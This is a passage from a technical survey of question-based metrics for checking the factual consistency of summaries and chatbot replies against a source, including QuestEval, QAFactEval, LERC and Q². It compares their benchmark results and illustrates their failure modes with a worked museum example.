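The systems are in the same order in both columns, which is encouraging, although four closely related systems make a small test. The absolute scores are hard to interpret, since one system scored only 46 out of 100 even though people judged its replies faithful four times out of five.

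*Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* (2023) measured faithfulness on Wizard of Wikipedia with FEQA and QuestEval, and reported that its model beat an earlier system, KnowledGPT, on both. QuestEval, unlike FEQA, has a recall component, so a higher QuestEval score could partly mean that a model used more of the passage.

Macina and colleagues used QuestEval to measure answer relevance in their teacher-student dialogues, comparing each student question with the teacher's answer. Dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played both roles scored 0.44, compared with 0.28 for copied textbook sentences and 0.25 for answers picked out of the text. Human relevance ratings followed the same order (0.97, 0.58 and 0.32).

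It is not obvious why this should work, because a question and a good answer to it do not state the same facts. An answer may score well by repeating the question's wording. The GPT-3.5 answers were also much longer, about 85 tokens against 14 to 20 for the others, which gave them more chances to contain whatever QuestEval asked about. Transcripts of real maths lessons scored only 0.21. Macina and colleagues warn against comparing these directly with the generated dialogues, but the low figure suggests that the score reflects conversational style as well as relevance.

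Unlike these studies, *TRUE* tests whether QuestEval can tell a grounded reply from an ungrounded one. It uses three sets of replies that people had labeled for consistency with a source. The figures are again ROC AUC on a scale of 100, and the baseline is word-level F1 between reply and source.

| Dataset | Examples | QuestEval | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 836 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| Q² data | 1,088 | 72.2 | 65.9 |
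| DialFact | 8,689 | 77.3 | 72.3 |

On BEGIN, measuring word overlap worked slightly better than QuestEval. *TRUE* explains this by an unusually large gap in word overlap between that dataset's grounded and ungrounded replies. QuestEval led by five or six points on the other two datasets, where overlap was less informative. That is a modest gain for a metric that runs two neural networks many times per reply, and Q², a question-based metric designed for dialogue, did better on both of those datasets.

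### The formula and the released code

Running QuestEval today will probably give a different score from the one the formulas define. The precision formula uses only F1, but the released code averages three scores for each answer: F1, BERTScore and answerability, which is the model's confidence that the text contains an answer. This change helps with paraphrase. *Data-QuestEval* (2021), a version for checking text against tables, explains the move to BERTScore with an example in which the table lists "France" as a place of birth and the text calls the person "French", a match that F1 gives no credit for. In the museum example, BERTScore should give Reply B more credit than F1 does for "its current site".

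The average is also more lenient towards errors. Reply A gives 1974 as the year the museum opened, but the source gives 1931, so F1 is 0. The source does contain an opening date, however, so answerability is close to 1, which alone gives the wrong answer about a third of the maximum score. BERTScore may add more because two years are similar kinds of word. The formula's strictness may be preferable for dialogue full of dates, names and prices.

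The code also turns on the weighter by default only for summaries, so a dialogue score normally uses equal weights. Users can replace the T5 models, which will change the scores again. To track these choices, the code prints a version string listing the models and similarity scores in use.

Differences of this kind can be larger than the differences between systems. Ji and colleagues measured an FEQA score of 40.83 for GPT-2 with NPH, while the original NPH paper had reported 28.98 for the same system. This gap of almost 12 points is larger than RHO's 7-point lead over that system on FEQA. A question-based score copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline, and a fair comparison requires scoring every system with the same code and models.

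## How QAFactEval compares answers, and where question-based checks fail

QuestEval's score depends on which models write and answer the questions, and on how the code compares answers. To measure how much each choice matters, Fabbri and colleagues divided the question-based check into five parts and tried several options for each. They named the best combination QAFactEval. Like QuestEval's precision half, it takes its questions only from the summary.

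### The five parts

1. Answer selection picks the phrases to ask about. QAFactEval uses the short noun phrases in the summary.
2. Question generation writes a question for each phrase. QAFactEval does this with BART-large, a language model trained here on statements paired with questions about them.
3. Question filtering works much as in QuestEval. A second model, Electra-large, tries to answer each question from the summary itself, and QAFactEval drops the question if there is no answer or if the answer has a word F1 below 0.60 with the chosen phrase.
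4. Question answering puts the remaining questions to the source. If Electra-large judges that the source contains no answer, the question scores 0. Fabbri and colleagues call this the answerability penalty.
5. Answer overlap compares the source's answer with the phrase from the summary. QAFactEval uses LERC, a score that a model has learned from human ratings.

With Q(r) again standing for the questions that survive filtering, the result is a plain average:

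QAFactEval = (1/|Q(r)|) · Σ P(s, q) · L(q, a, A(s, q)), summed over the pairs (q, a) in Q(r)

P(s, q) is 1 if the source can answer the question and 0 if it cannot, and L is the LERC score.

Fabbri and colleagues changed one part of the metric at a time and measured how each change affected its balanced accuracy at separating consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
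|---|---|
| Complete QAFactEval | 77.5 |
| Longest noun phrases instead of short ones | 75.7 |
| Named entities only | 66.4 |
| BART-large trained on SQuAD as question writer | 74.3 |
| T5-base as question writer | 67.0 |
| Weakest of the other answering models | 75.7 |
| Exact match to compare answers | 68.4 |
| No filter | 73.8 |
| No penalty | 72.1 |
| No filter and no penalty | 67.4 |

Asking only about named entities works badly because a summary in these data contains about three of them, whereas the other selection methods find more than ten phrases to ask about.

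Switching to the T5-base question generator, which QuestEval uses, lowers the score by 10.5 points. Nearly half the words in its questions (47%) do not occur in the summary, and some of the questions are about things the summary never mentions. BART-large generates longer questions, about 17 tokens instead of 10, and takes most of the words from the summary, though the results can be clumsy. For a summary saying that Paul Merson, a football pundit, is unhappy about a player's call-up to the England squad, BART-large generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" A more fluent model's question was only about what Merson was not happy with. The answering model found the right phrase in the article when given the clumsy question, but picked a different complaint when given the fluent one.

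Changing the answering model has little effect, since the weakest alternative lowers performance by only 1.8 points. But every run still used Electra-large to determine which questions were answerable, so the comparison covers only the wording of the answers. Removing the penalty for unanswerable questions lowers performance by 5.4 points, which suggests that determining whether an answer exists matters more than the wording.

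The penalty can also give a correct phrase a score of 0. In an example about the rock group Twisted Sister, the summary correctly says that "the band" will perform two shows, but Electra-large classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable. If forced to answer, it would have output "Twisted Sister", which LERC scores at 0.80.

Differences of a point or two in the table deserve little weight, because Fabbri and colleagues chose the components using the same validation data, and each run used only a fifth of it for testing.

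### When two answers mean the same thing

Suppose a summary has "US" where the source has "United States". Exact match and word F1 both give the pair 0. Word F1 would give "United Kingdom" 0.5 against "United States", so it scores the wrong country higher than the right one. A score based on answerability alone would credit both "US" and "United Kingdom".

BERTScore and LERC can recognise different words for the same thing. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) report that, with scores rescaled to run from roughly 0 to 1, BERTScore gave "EU" and "European Union" 0.73 and LERC gave them 0.84. Both did worse when the match required knowledge of the world, giving "Six-time Olympic gold medalist" and "Usain Bolt" about 0.35.

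Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues introduced LERC in *MOCHA* (2020). They collected human ratings for 40,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect). They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the rating from the passage, the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer. On question sets left out of training, LERC's predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, compared with 0.62 for METEOR and 0.45 for BERTScore. The researchers also wrote 200 pairs of similarly worded answers in which one was better. LERC scored the better answer higher in 80% of pairs, compared with 66% for BERTScore.

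LERC handles numbers poorly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a character has a bounty on his head at the age of 18. LERC gave the answer "19" full marks, while the human rating was 1. The training data may be partly responsible. One of the question sets tests numerical reasoning, and Chen and colleagues removed every case from it in which both answers were numbers, because a different number was always wrong. This saved rating effort but left LERC without examples of that mistake. The version in QAFactEval was trained on the same ratings, so it probably has the same weakness.

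Reply A shows why this matters. Assume that QAFactEval treats the years as noun phrases and writes four questions:

- "What opened in 1974?" (expected answer: the museum)
- "When did the museum open?" (1974)
- "Where did the museum move in 1931?" (its present building)
- "When did the museum move to its present building?" (1931)

The two questions that contain a wrong date have no answer in the source. A model forced to answer them anyway would probably output "the museum" and "its present building", which match Reply A perfectly, so only the penalty catches these errors. The "when" questions have answers in the source, so detecting the errors there depends on whether LERC scores 1931 and 1974 as different.

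| Reply A's score | LERC separates the years | LERC treats them as equal |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Without the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |

Reply B should score close to 1 if the answering model correctly links "it" to the museum. "1974" matches exactly, and a learned score should rate the match between "its current site" and "its present building" above its word F1 of 0.33. Reply C should score 0, because the source contains nothing about a lovely place.

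### Does better matching make a better metric?

Deutsch and Roth tested LERC and word F1 on 600 pairs of expected and predicted answers from two question-based metrics, FEQA and QAEval, after labeling whether the answers in each pair meant the same thing. QAEval compares a summary with a human reference, where paraphrase is common. On one set of its pairs, LERC was right 88.0% of the time and word F1 79.5%. FEQA compares a summary with its source. Because much of the summaries' text was copied from the source, word F1 did about as well as LERC (91.0% against 88.5%, a statistical tie).

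They then ran the complete metrics with each method of comparing answers. FEQA's Pearson correlation with human ratings of consistency stayed between 0.15 and 0.20 for every method. When they used QAEval to compare SummEval summaries of the same article, accepting every answer as correct worked as well as the best comparison method. They suggest that this is because the SummEval summaries are so faithful, with an average consistency rating of 4.7 out of 5, that an answer found in one is nearly always right. On an older collection where the answering model made more mistakes, comparing answers improved the ranking of systems.

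Fabbri and colleagues found much the same with the original LERC, which is the version Deutsch and Roth used. It scored 71.8, practically the same as word F1 (71.7) and slightly below answerability alone (73.3). QAFactEval gained nine points over exact match only when they retrained LERC from a bigger language model, which raised the score to 77.3, and to 77.5 with a better starting point. So a sufficiently good comparison does seem to help.

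### Results on the SummaC benchmark

The test data come from *SummaC* (2021), which combines six collections of machine-written news summaries that people had checked for consistency with the article. The share of consistent summaries ranges from 7% to 91% across the collections, so the benchmark uses balanced accuracy. Each metric has a separate pass mark for each collection, chosen using separate validation data. Fabbri and colleagues changed some of the labels, so their figures differ slightly from the original ones.

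| Metric | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| QuestEval | 68.2 |
| Best entailment metric | 75.7 |
| QAFactEval | 77.8 |
| QAFactEval with entailment, trained on artificial errors | 78.3 |
| QAFactEval with entailment, tuned on human labels | 79.5 |

The paper reports a 14% gain over earlier question-based metrics. This is a relative gain, from 68.2 to 77.8, or 9.6 percentage points.

QAFactEval's lead over the entailment metric is much smaller, at 2.1 points. QAFactEval scored higher on five of the six collections, but the entailment metric scored higher on the sixth (89.8 against 84.1). The significance tests covered only the tuned combination, which was reliably better than earlier work on the benchmark as a whole. It was tuned on human labels from the same collections it was tested on, so a developer with a new kind of text would have to collect labels first.

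QAFactEval also correlates better with human ratings of single summaries in most cases. On SummEval, its Pearson correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for QuestEval. But on a collection in which annotators had marked errors word by word, QuestEval did better, with 0.45 against 0.29.

Question-based metrics are slow. When *SummaC* timed several metrics on the same graphics processor, QuestEval processed 23 documents a minute and FEQA 34, while the paper's own entailment metrics processed more than 430. FEQA was the less accurate of the two question-based metrics, scoring 58.7 on the original labels.

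### Why the questions point to the wrong phrases

A question-based metric seems to explain its score, because each failed question points to a phrase that might be wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested whether these phrases match the individual errors that annotators had marked in three sets of summaries.

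QuestEval and QAFactEval did fairly well at judging whole summaries, beating the comparison methods on one set, roughly matching them on another and doing worse on the third. But on all three sets, they were worse at locating errors than a trivial method that flags any content word missing from the source.

The main cause is that questions contain errors carried over from the text being checked. "What opened in 1974?" is meant to test the phrase "the museum" in Reply A. That phrase is correct, but the question fails because its date is wrong. "Where did the museum move in 1931?" fails for the same reason. If the comparison of years works, QAFactEval gives Reply A a reasonable score of 0, but it flags every phrase, so someone correcting the reply would not learn that only the dates are wrong.

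Exact word matching would do no better here, since every word of Reply A is in the source. Word matching did well in the study partly because many errors introduced new material. In one set of one-sentence summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about faulty summaries contained something absent from the source, compared with 45% for QuestEval, which writes shorter questions. On a set of longer summaries, QAFactEval correctly passed 93% of supported phrases when the question was free of errors, but only 65% when the question had inherited material that the source lacked.

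Inherited errors do little harm when the goal is to score the whole text. They occur only if the text already contains an error, so the extra failed questions lower a score that should be low. This helps explain why QAFactEval benefits from long questions even though they make its explanations worse.

Shorter questions have a different problem, which is that the source can contain more than one correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a summary that correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the answering model picks those counties, "Cambridgeshire" looks wrong.

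To test whether better questions would solve this, people wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest clear question, the longest reasonable one and some in between. None of the three lengths located errors better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Choosing the most helpful question for each phrase improved the results, but that required knowing in advance which phrases were wrong.

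The metrics' questions also cover only noun phrases and names, so they did not directly test around a quarter of the wrong words in these summaries.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment. They point out that a long question and its answer together contain almost the whole sentence, so checking them against the source is already a weak form of entailment, with an extra step that can fail. This is a strong argument against QAFactEval's design, but a weaker one against using questions at all.

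Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, keep the question format but make each question as small as possible. Their method, QASemConsistency, splits a text into question-answer pairs that each express one relation between an action and something involved in it. A classifier or an LLM then judges whether the source supports each pair. For Reply A, the pairs would be roughly these:

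| Question | Answer | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| What opened? | the museum | yes |
| When did something open? | in 1974 | no |
| What moved? | the museum | yes |
| Where did something move? | to its present building | yes |
| When did something move? | in 1931 | no |

This isolates the two dates, but it also gives Reply A 3/5, a high score for a reply that gets both of its facts wrong. A developer who needs a verdict on the whole reply might therefore require every pair to pass. Vague questions can also let errors through. If the source also mentioned a café that opened in 1974, a checker given only the source and the pair "When did something open? In 1974" could accept it.

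When people judged the pairs, the share of supported pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with human comparisons of 37 pairs of news summaries, compared with 0.2 for the older question-based approach. On 16 pairs of biographies, the older approach had a slightly higher correlation (0.81 against 0.71), but the sample was too small to show which was better. When GPT-4o judged the pairs instead, the correlation on the news summaries fell to 0.54. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on individual pairs was between 76% and 82%, depending on the type of text.

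### Letting an LLM write and answer the questions

QAFactEval is still in use. *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025) includes it among four metrics for checking text that LLMs write from structured data. But developers no longer need to train separate models to write the questions and answer them, because a single LLM can do both.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023) found almost no correlation (-0.06) between human judgements and a question-based score computed with an LLM. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) adds a useful safeguard. The LLM writes questions and an answer key from a summary, then answers the questions from the same summary. Because the text is the same, any mismatch with the key must come from the questions or the answering. The safeguard resembles QAFactEval's filter, but produces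 a score for the checking process.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent version of the question-based check. An LLM writes 4 to 10 questions about a summary, with answers, and is told to include "how" and "why" questions as well as questions about names and dates. It then answers them from the source or returns "unanswerable". The metric compares the two answers to each question and counts any similarity of 0.6 or less as 0. The final score is the average over the questions.

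The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings of consistency, using a 32-billion-parameter model to write and answer the questions.

| Summaries | QuestEval | LLM, word overlap | LLM, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail), one system | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| News (XSum), one system | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Scientific papers | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
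| Government reports | -0.18 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Reddit posts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Patents | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The LLM version with word overlap matches or beats QuestEval on every dataset, with clear gains on some long documents. On the two datasets with only one system, where it has to judge single summaries, it still agrees only weakly with people. Using an LLM does not always improve results, since an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than QuestEval on SummEval (0.45 with word overlap). Nguyen and colleagues did not test QAFactEval, so it is unclear whether their method is better than the strongest older metric.

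Word overlap was steadier than embeddings, which compare answers using vectors that represent their meaning. This is surprising given the results with LERC, though unlike general embeddings, LERC was trained for the task. Word overlap still gives "US" and "United States" a score of 0.

Using an LLM doesn't by itself stop a question from inheriting an error, because the questions still come from the text being checked. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the computing needed for both steps as a weakness of question-based metrics. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a cheaper option, MiniCheck, a small model trained to verify text against a source, which matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

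### What carries over to dialogue

Fabbri and colleagues tested QAFactEval only on news summaries, and Kamoi and colleagues warn that other kinds of text, including dialogue, may contain different errors. *TRUE* tested metrics on dialogue but did not include QAFactEval, so the evidence for using QAFactEval on replies is indirect.

Question-based and entailment metrics also complement each other in dialogue. *TRUE* averaged the scores of one question-based metric and two entailment metrics. The combination reached ROC AUCs of 82.8 and 90.4 on two of the paper's three dialogue datasets, higher than any single metric. On the third, a few simple similarity scores did as well or slightly better.

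Small talk can cause the metrics to misjudge a reply. The researchers examined 62 dialogue replies that at least one of the three metrics had misjudged, and in 10 of them the problem was a personal statement. One reply contained the remark "I've never heard of stamps" before correctly explaining the word "philately". QAFactEval's penalty would probably apply to that remark in the same way as to Reply C's "lovely place".

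Averaging can also hide a small error in a long reply, because a single wrong fact barely lowers the score when most of the questions have the right answer. *TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead of the average, although this rejects more replies that are fine.

Short replies contain few phrases that QAFactEval can turn into questions. A summary has more than ten, but Reply B has two or three, so one bad question can change its score by a third or a half. Even some of the summaries in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* were so short that there was little to ask about. If the filter removes every question, there is no score because the formula divides by zero.

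Cattan and colleagues come closest to testing small question-answer pairs on dialogue, with data that include 41 answers from AI search engines. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 79% on these answers and 76% on news summaries. But each answer responds to a single query, so the test provides little evidence about replies that depend on earlier turns. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) designed the question-based metric *Q²* for dialogue, and it compares answers by entailment instead of word overlap.

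## Question-based scores for dialogue replies

A news summary consists almost entirely of statements that its source should support, but a chatbot's reply may also contain an opinion, a greeting or a question to the user, which no document will support. For *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers label 1,317 sentences from the replies in *FaithDial*. Only 40% gave objective information, while 41% expressed the speaker's own opinions, feelings or experiences, and the rest were agreement, feedback, suggestions or advice. A metric that treats every noun phrase as a factual claim will therefore check many phrases it should ignore.

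Replies also depend on earlier turns. In Reply B, "it" means the museum, which isn't named in the reply. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) found at least one pronoun in 42.1% of the claims in DialFact, a collection of dialogue replies for checking against Wikipedia.

### How Q² scores a reply

Honovich and colleagues were the first to apply question-based scoring to dialogue. Q² works from the reply and the source, without the history:

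1. It marks every named entity and noun phrase in the reply as a possible answer.
2. T5-base writes five questions for each of these phrases.
3. A second model, Albert-Xlarge, answers each question from the reply. Q² drops the question unless the answer is exactly the original phrase. It also drops questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or that mention "my" or "your". From what remains, it keeps the top-ranked question for each phrase.
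4. Albert-Xlarge answers the remaining questions from the source, or returns no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers to each question and averages the results.

The pronoun rule in step 3 is there to remove opinions and personal remarks. It also removes most questions to the user, such as "Have you been there?"

In step 5, identical answers score 1, and a question that the source can't answer scores 0. In all other cases, Q² uses an entailment classifier to check whether the question followed by the source's answer entails the same question followed by the reply's answer. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If the result is neutral, Q² uses word F1 instead. Honovich and colleagues give the example "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", with "Los Angeles" in the source and "LA" in the reply. The two answers share no words, but a classifier can recognise that one entails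 the other.

The final average has the same form as QAFactEval's, with this comparison in place of LERC.

If no valid question remains, Q² runs the classifier once on the whole source and the whole reply, and scores the reply 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The paper gives two different orders for these texts, but the source needs to come first because the test is whether the source entails the reply.

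### The museum replies

If Q² writes the same four questions for Reply A as QAFactEval did, the two that contain a false date should again score 0. For the two "when" questions, the classifier compares 1931 with 1974. Each question scores 0 if the classifier labels the pair a contradiction, and also if it labels the pair neutral, because the word F1 is 0. Reply A would get credit for a wrong date only if the classifier wrongly labeled the pair entailment. Its total should therefore be 0, or up to 0.5 if the answering model overlooks the false dates in the other two questions.

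Reply B gets 1 for "1974". It gets 1 for "its current site" against "its present building" if the classifier finds entailment, and 0.33 if it doesn't. But Q² may also generate the question "What has been at its current site since 1974?" The reply's answer is "It" and the source's is "the museum". Without the dialogue history, the classifier has little basis for matching these answers, and they share no words. The correct reply could therefore score from 0.44 to 1, depending on which questions Q² generates and how the classifier labels the answers.

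Reply C's score depends on a single question. T5 might generate "What is it?" from "it's a lovely place", and this question passes the pronoun rule because it contains neither "I" nor "my". The source contains nothing about a lovely place, so Reply C gets 0. If the question fails the check in step 3, the fallback applies, and Reply C gets 0.5 because the museum sentence neither entails nor contradicts it.

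### Tests on single replies

To test Q², Honovich and colleagues labeled chatbot replies for factual consistency. The replies came from MemNet and dodecaDialogue, two chatbots that other researchers had trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Three members of the team read each chatbot's replies until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones. They then labeled the other chatbot's reply at the same points in the dialogues, which gave 1,088 labeled replies in total. Their agreement on a sample of 100 was high (a kappa of 0.85).

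Some of the errors resemble Reply A's. In one example, the source states that Italian cuisine heavily influenced French cuisine, and the chatbot's reply reverses this. In another, coffee is "slightly acidic" in the source but "very acidic" in the reply.

The table shows mean scores for the replies the researchers first selected and for random samples from each system. The scores in the fourth column use word F1 instead of the entailment classifier.

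| System | Replies | Q² | Q² with word F1 | Questions the source can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue | inconsistent | 0.238 | 0.159 | 55% |
| dodecaDialogue | consistent | 0.696 | 0.516 | 15% |
| dodecaDialogue | random | 0.496 | 0.349 | 30% |
| MemNet | inconsistent | 0.135 | 0.123 | 62% |
| MemNet | consistent | 0.756 | 0.661 | 10% |
| MemNet | random | 0.448 | 0.387 | 32% |

On average, Q² clearly separates consistent replies from inconsistent ones. Much of the separation seems to come from unanswerable questions, which make up more than half of the questions about inconsistent replies. The classifier widens the gap by raising the scores of consistent replies more than those of inconsistent ones.

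Q² is less dependable on single replies. Honovich and colleagues counted any reply that scored above 0.5 as consistent, which classified 77.3% of replies correctly. Accuracy was 73.1% with word F1 in place of the classifier, and 65.3% with the classifier alone, applied to the whole reply. Guessing would give 50%, because half the replies were consistent. Q² caught 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also rejected 32.1% of the consistent ones, so a developer who used it to filter training data would lose about a third of the good replies. The threshold was arbitrary, and tuning it might help.

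On Topical-Chat, Q² had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with human ratings of 260 replies. The best version of USR, an earlier reference-free metric for dialogue, reached 0.45. Q² had a larger lead in Pearson correlation (0.47 against 0.32). The raters judged how well each reply used the given fact, which is not quite the same as consistency, because a reply that ignores the fact could contain no errors and still get a low rating.

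A third test used Dialogue NLI, where the source is a sentence from a persona or an earlier turn. For example, "I'm a doctor" is inconsistent with an earlier "I'm a manager". Q² classified 74.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for the entailment classifier alone. Honovich and colleagues switched off the pronoun rule for this test because they wanted to check statements about "I". They also lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 after tuning it on separate data. A chatbot with both a persona and a document would need the rule off for some parts of a reply and on for others. Honovich and colleagues suggest sorting parts of a reply into small talk, persona and fact, and checking each against its own source, but they leave this to future work.

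### Why the system-level correlation is 0.98

Honovich and colleagues also report a system-level correlation of 0.98, far higher than any correlation above, for a test on five simulated systems. They built these systems from 244 points in the dialogues where one chatbot had given a consistent reply and the other an inconsistent one. For each system, they drew 350 of these points at random, with replacement, and picked replies so that 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% were inconsistent, depending on the system. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the five average scores and the human labels, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

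If consistent replies score g on average and inconsistent ones score b, a simulated system with a share c of inconsistent replies has an expected score of

(1 − c) · g + c · b

If g is greater than b, this falls steadily as c rises. Any metric that scores good replies higher than bad ones on average will therefore tend to rank the five systems correctly, however many individual replies it gets wrong. In the same test, word overlap with the source reached 0.88 and BERTScore 0.85.

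Real systems differ in more than how often they give bad replies. One may copy more or write longer replies, and a metric may score it higher for that reason. For example, the researchers labeled 544 replies from each of the two actual chatbots and found that 34.2% were inconsistent for dodecaDialogue and 50.4% for MemNet. On the random samples, Q² also scores dodecaDialogue higher (0.496 against 0.448), but word overlap scores MemNet slightly higher (0.337 against 0.325), and BERTScore also ranks MemNet first. This is only one comparison, but it is a better reason to prefer Q² than the figure of 0.98.

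### Where Q² goes wrong

In a conversation about the colour purple, dodecaDialogue replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The source supports the second sentence. Q² generated two valid questions, one of which was "What is purple?" The reply's answer was "my favorite color", which didn't match the source. The pronoun rule missed this because it checks for "my" in the question, and here "my" was in the answer. Even if the other question scored 1, the reply would get only 0.5, which counts as inconsistent at the threshold above.

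Q² often can't generate a valid question from small talk. About 20% of the randomly sampled replies had no valid question, compared with 6–8% of the replies chosen for labeling, probably because the researchers had skipped consistent replies that were only small talk, such as "Hi, how are you?" The main test therefore contains less small talk than ordinary dialogue does. Small talk can also distort comparisons between systems. If every factual reply from a chatbot scored 1, but a fifth of its replies were small talk that got the fallback score of 0.5, its average would be 0.9.

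Pronouns cause some of the missing questions too. Honovich and colleagues give the example "he won an album of his own in 2015", where a good question requires knowing who "he" is. In other cases Q² generates a question but resolves the pronoun incorrectly. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a correct reply that calls the film *Home Alone* a comedy but refers to it only as "it". Q² generated the question "What is it called?" The answer from the reply was "comedy" and the answer from the document was "home alone", so Q² rejected the reply.

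Q² also made the opposite error and passed a reply that was mostly an opinion the document didn't support. Its question was about the fragment "I guess it is about time", and the classifier wrongly accepted the answer "time".

Larger models help with some of this. *TRUE* rebuilt Q² using T5-11B, which is about fifty times the size of T5-base, for all three jobs. It also relaxed the check in step 3, so that the answer from the reply only had to overlap sufficiently with the original phrase. This version reached a ROC AUC of 80.9 on Honovich and colleagues' own data and 86.1 on DialFact, the best result of any single metric on both. But the DialFact test included only replies with a checkable claim, so small talk could do little to lower the score. Subtle errors were still difficult to detect. For example, one source describes "philately" as the English version of a French word, and a reply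 called it "actually a french word". The three best metrics in *TRUE*, including Q², all got this reply wrong.

### Removing small talk before scoring

Q² is designed to filter out small talk after generating its questions, whereas later work mostly filters it out first. *DialFact* (2021) separates personal or generic replies, which make no claim that an encyclopedia could verify, from replies worth checking. This works for whole replies, but many replies combine small talk with checkable claims.

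Kamei and colleagues therefore classify single sentences by whether they need a fact-check. They trained several models on 1,000 of their labeled sentences and tested them on the other 317. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, reached 88.3% accuracy. GPT-4 without this training reached 57.7%, about the same as labeling every sentence as needing no fact-check. Kamei and colleagues did not test whether the classifier improves a groundedness metric.

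It should remove the first sentence of the reply about purple and leave "it's between red and blue" for checking. But without the first sentence, nothing shows what "it" refers to, which makes the pronoun problem worse. Splitting by sentence also can't separate an opinion from a fact in the same sentence. Kamei and colleagues' rules exempt a sentence only if everything in it is subjective, so the earlier reply that joined a personal remark about stamps to a correct explanation of "philately" would go to the metric whole.

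*TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that offer emotional support, first marks whether each reply has factual content and then whether that content is hallucinated. Some of its averages leave out dialogues without any factual replies. Under a scheme like this, Reply C would get no groundedness score, which seems fairer than 0 or 0.5. A developer would also need to report how many replies had factual content.

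### Resolving pronouns

The obvious way to handle pronouns is to replace each one with the name it stands for before generating questions. When Honovich and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, Q² produced valid questions for more replies, but they did not report whether its scores became more accurate.

*Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (2023) replaced pronouns in DialFact claims before searching for evidence and judging each claim. According to Park and Zubiaga, the share of relevant documents found rose from 57% to 67%. But the replacement harmed the later steps of choosing evidence sentences and judging the claims, partly because replacing a pronoun with the wrong name can make a true claim false.

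Park and Zubiaga accept a rewritten claim only if it passes a test. An entailment classifier compares the rewritten claim with the history plus the original claim, in both directions. With e for the lower of the two entailment probabilities, c for the higher of the two contradiction probabilities and sim for the similarity of the claims' vector representations, the rewrite scores

0.4 · e + 0.2 · sim + 0.4 · (1 − c)

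If this is below 0.70, the original claim stays. 47% of the rewrites passed the test. The table shows how well a classifier then labelled claims as supported, refuted or undecidable, measured by F1 averaged over the three labels. The classifier received the correct evidence in the first column of results and only a single passage from a search in the second.

| Claims | Correct evidence | Searched evidence |
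|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| Pronouns replaced | 61.9 | 20.7 |
| Pronouns replaced, with the test | 62.9 | 23.2 |
| Rewritten in one step by an LLM | 56.9 | not tested |

The gains are small, and rewriting everything in one step with an LLM (Qwen2.5-14B) made the results worse, even though the prompt told it not to change the meaning. A newer model might do better. Some references can't be resolved at all. *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue* (2026) has a separate label for statements such as "I've never read that book" when the available context doesn't show which book the speaker means.

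Nandwani and colleagues avoid both questions and rewriting. They use a language model to measure how much more probable the reply becomes when the model sees the source as well as the history:

log P(r | s, h) − log P(r | h)

Both terms include the history, so the model can use the history to interpret "it". On the BEGIN benchmark, this score identified grounded replies with an F1 of 0.70, against 0.64 for a version without the history and 0.61 for Q². It might still do badly on Reply A, because the museum sentence would make almost all of that reply's wording more probable under the model. Unlike Q², it also doesn't produce questions and answers that show a developer what the score was based on.

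A more recent method keeps the questions and lets an LLM read the whole conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* calls its version Q&A consistency. An LLM writes K questions about a persona, with an answer aₖ to each. After each of the T turns, the history up to that point provides a new answer âₜ,ₖ, and an LLM judge decides whether the two agree:

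Q&A consistency = (1/TK) · Σ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ), summed over all turns and questions

J is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose the persona of a simulated patient includes social anxiety and a dislike of crowds. If the patient starts to sound enthusiastic about large parties, the answer to a question about social situations changes, even if no single line openly contradicts the persona. Pronouns are less of a problem because the LLM's input includes what they refer to. But the questions come from the persona, not from the reply as in Q², so if the patient invents a brother, there may be no question about him.

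### Q² in 2025 and 2026

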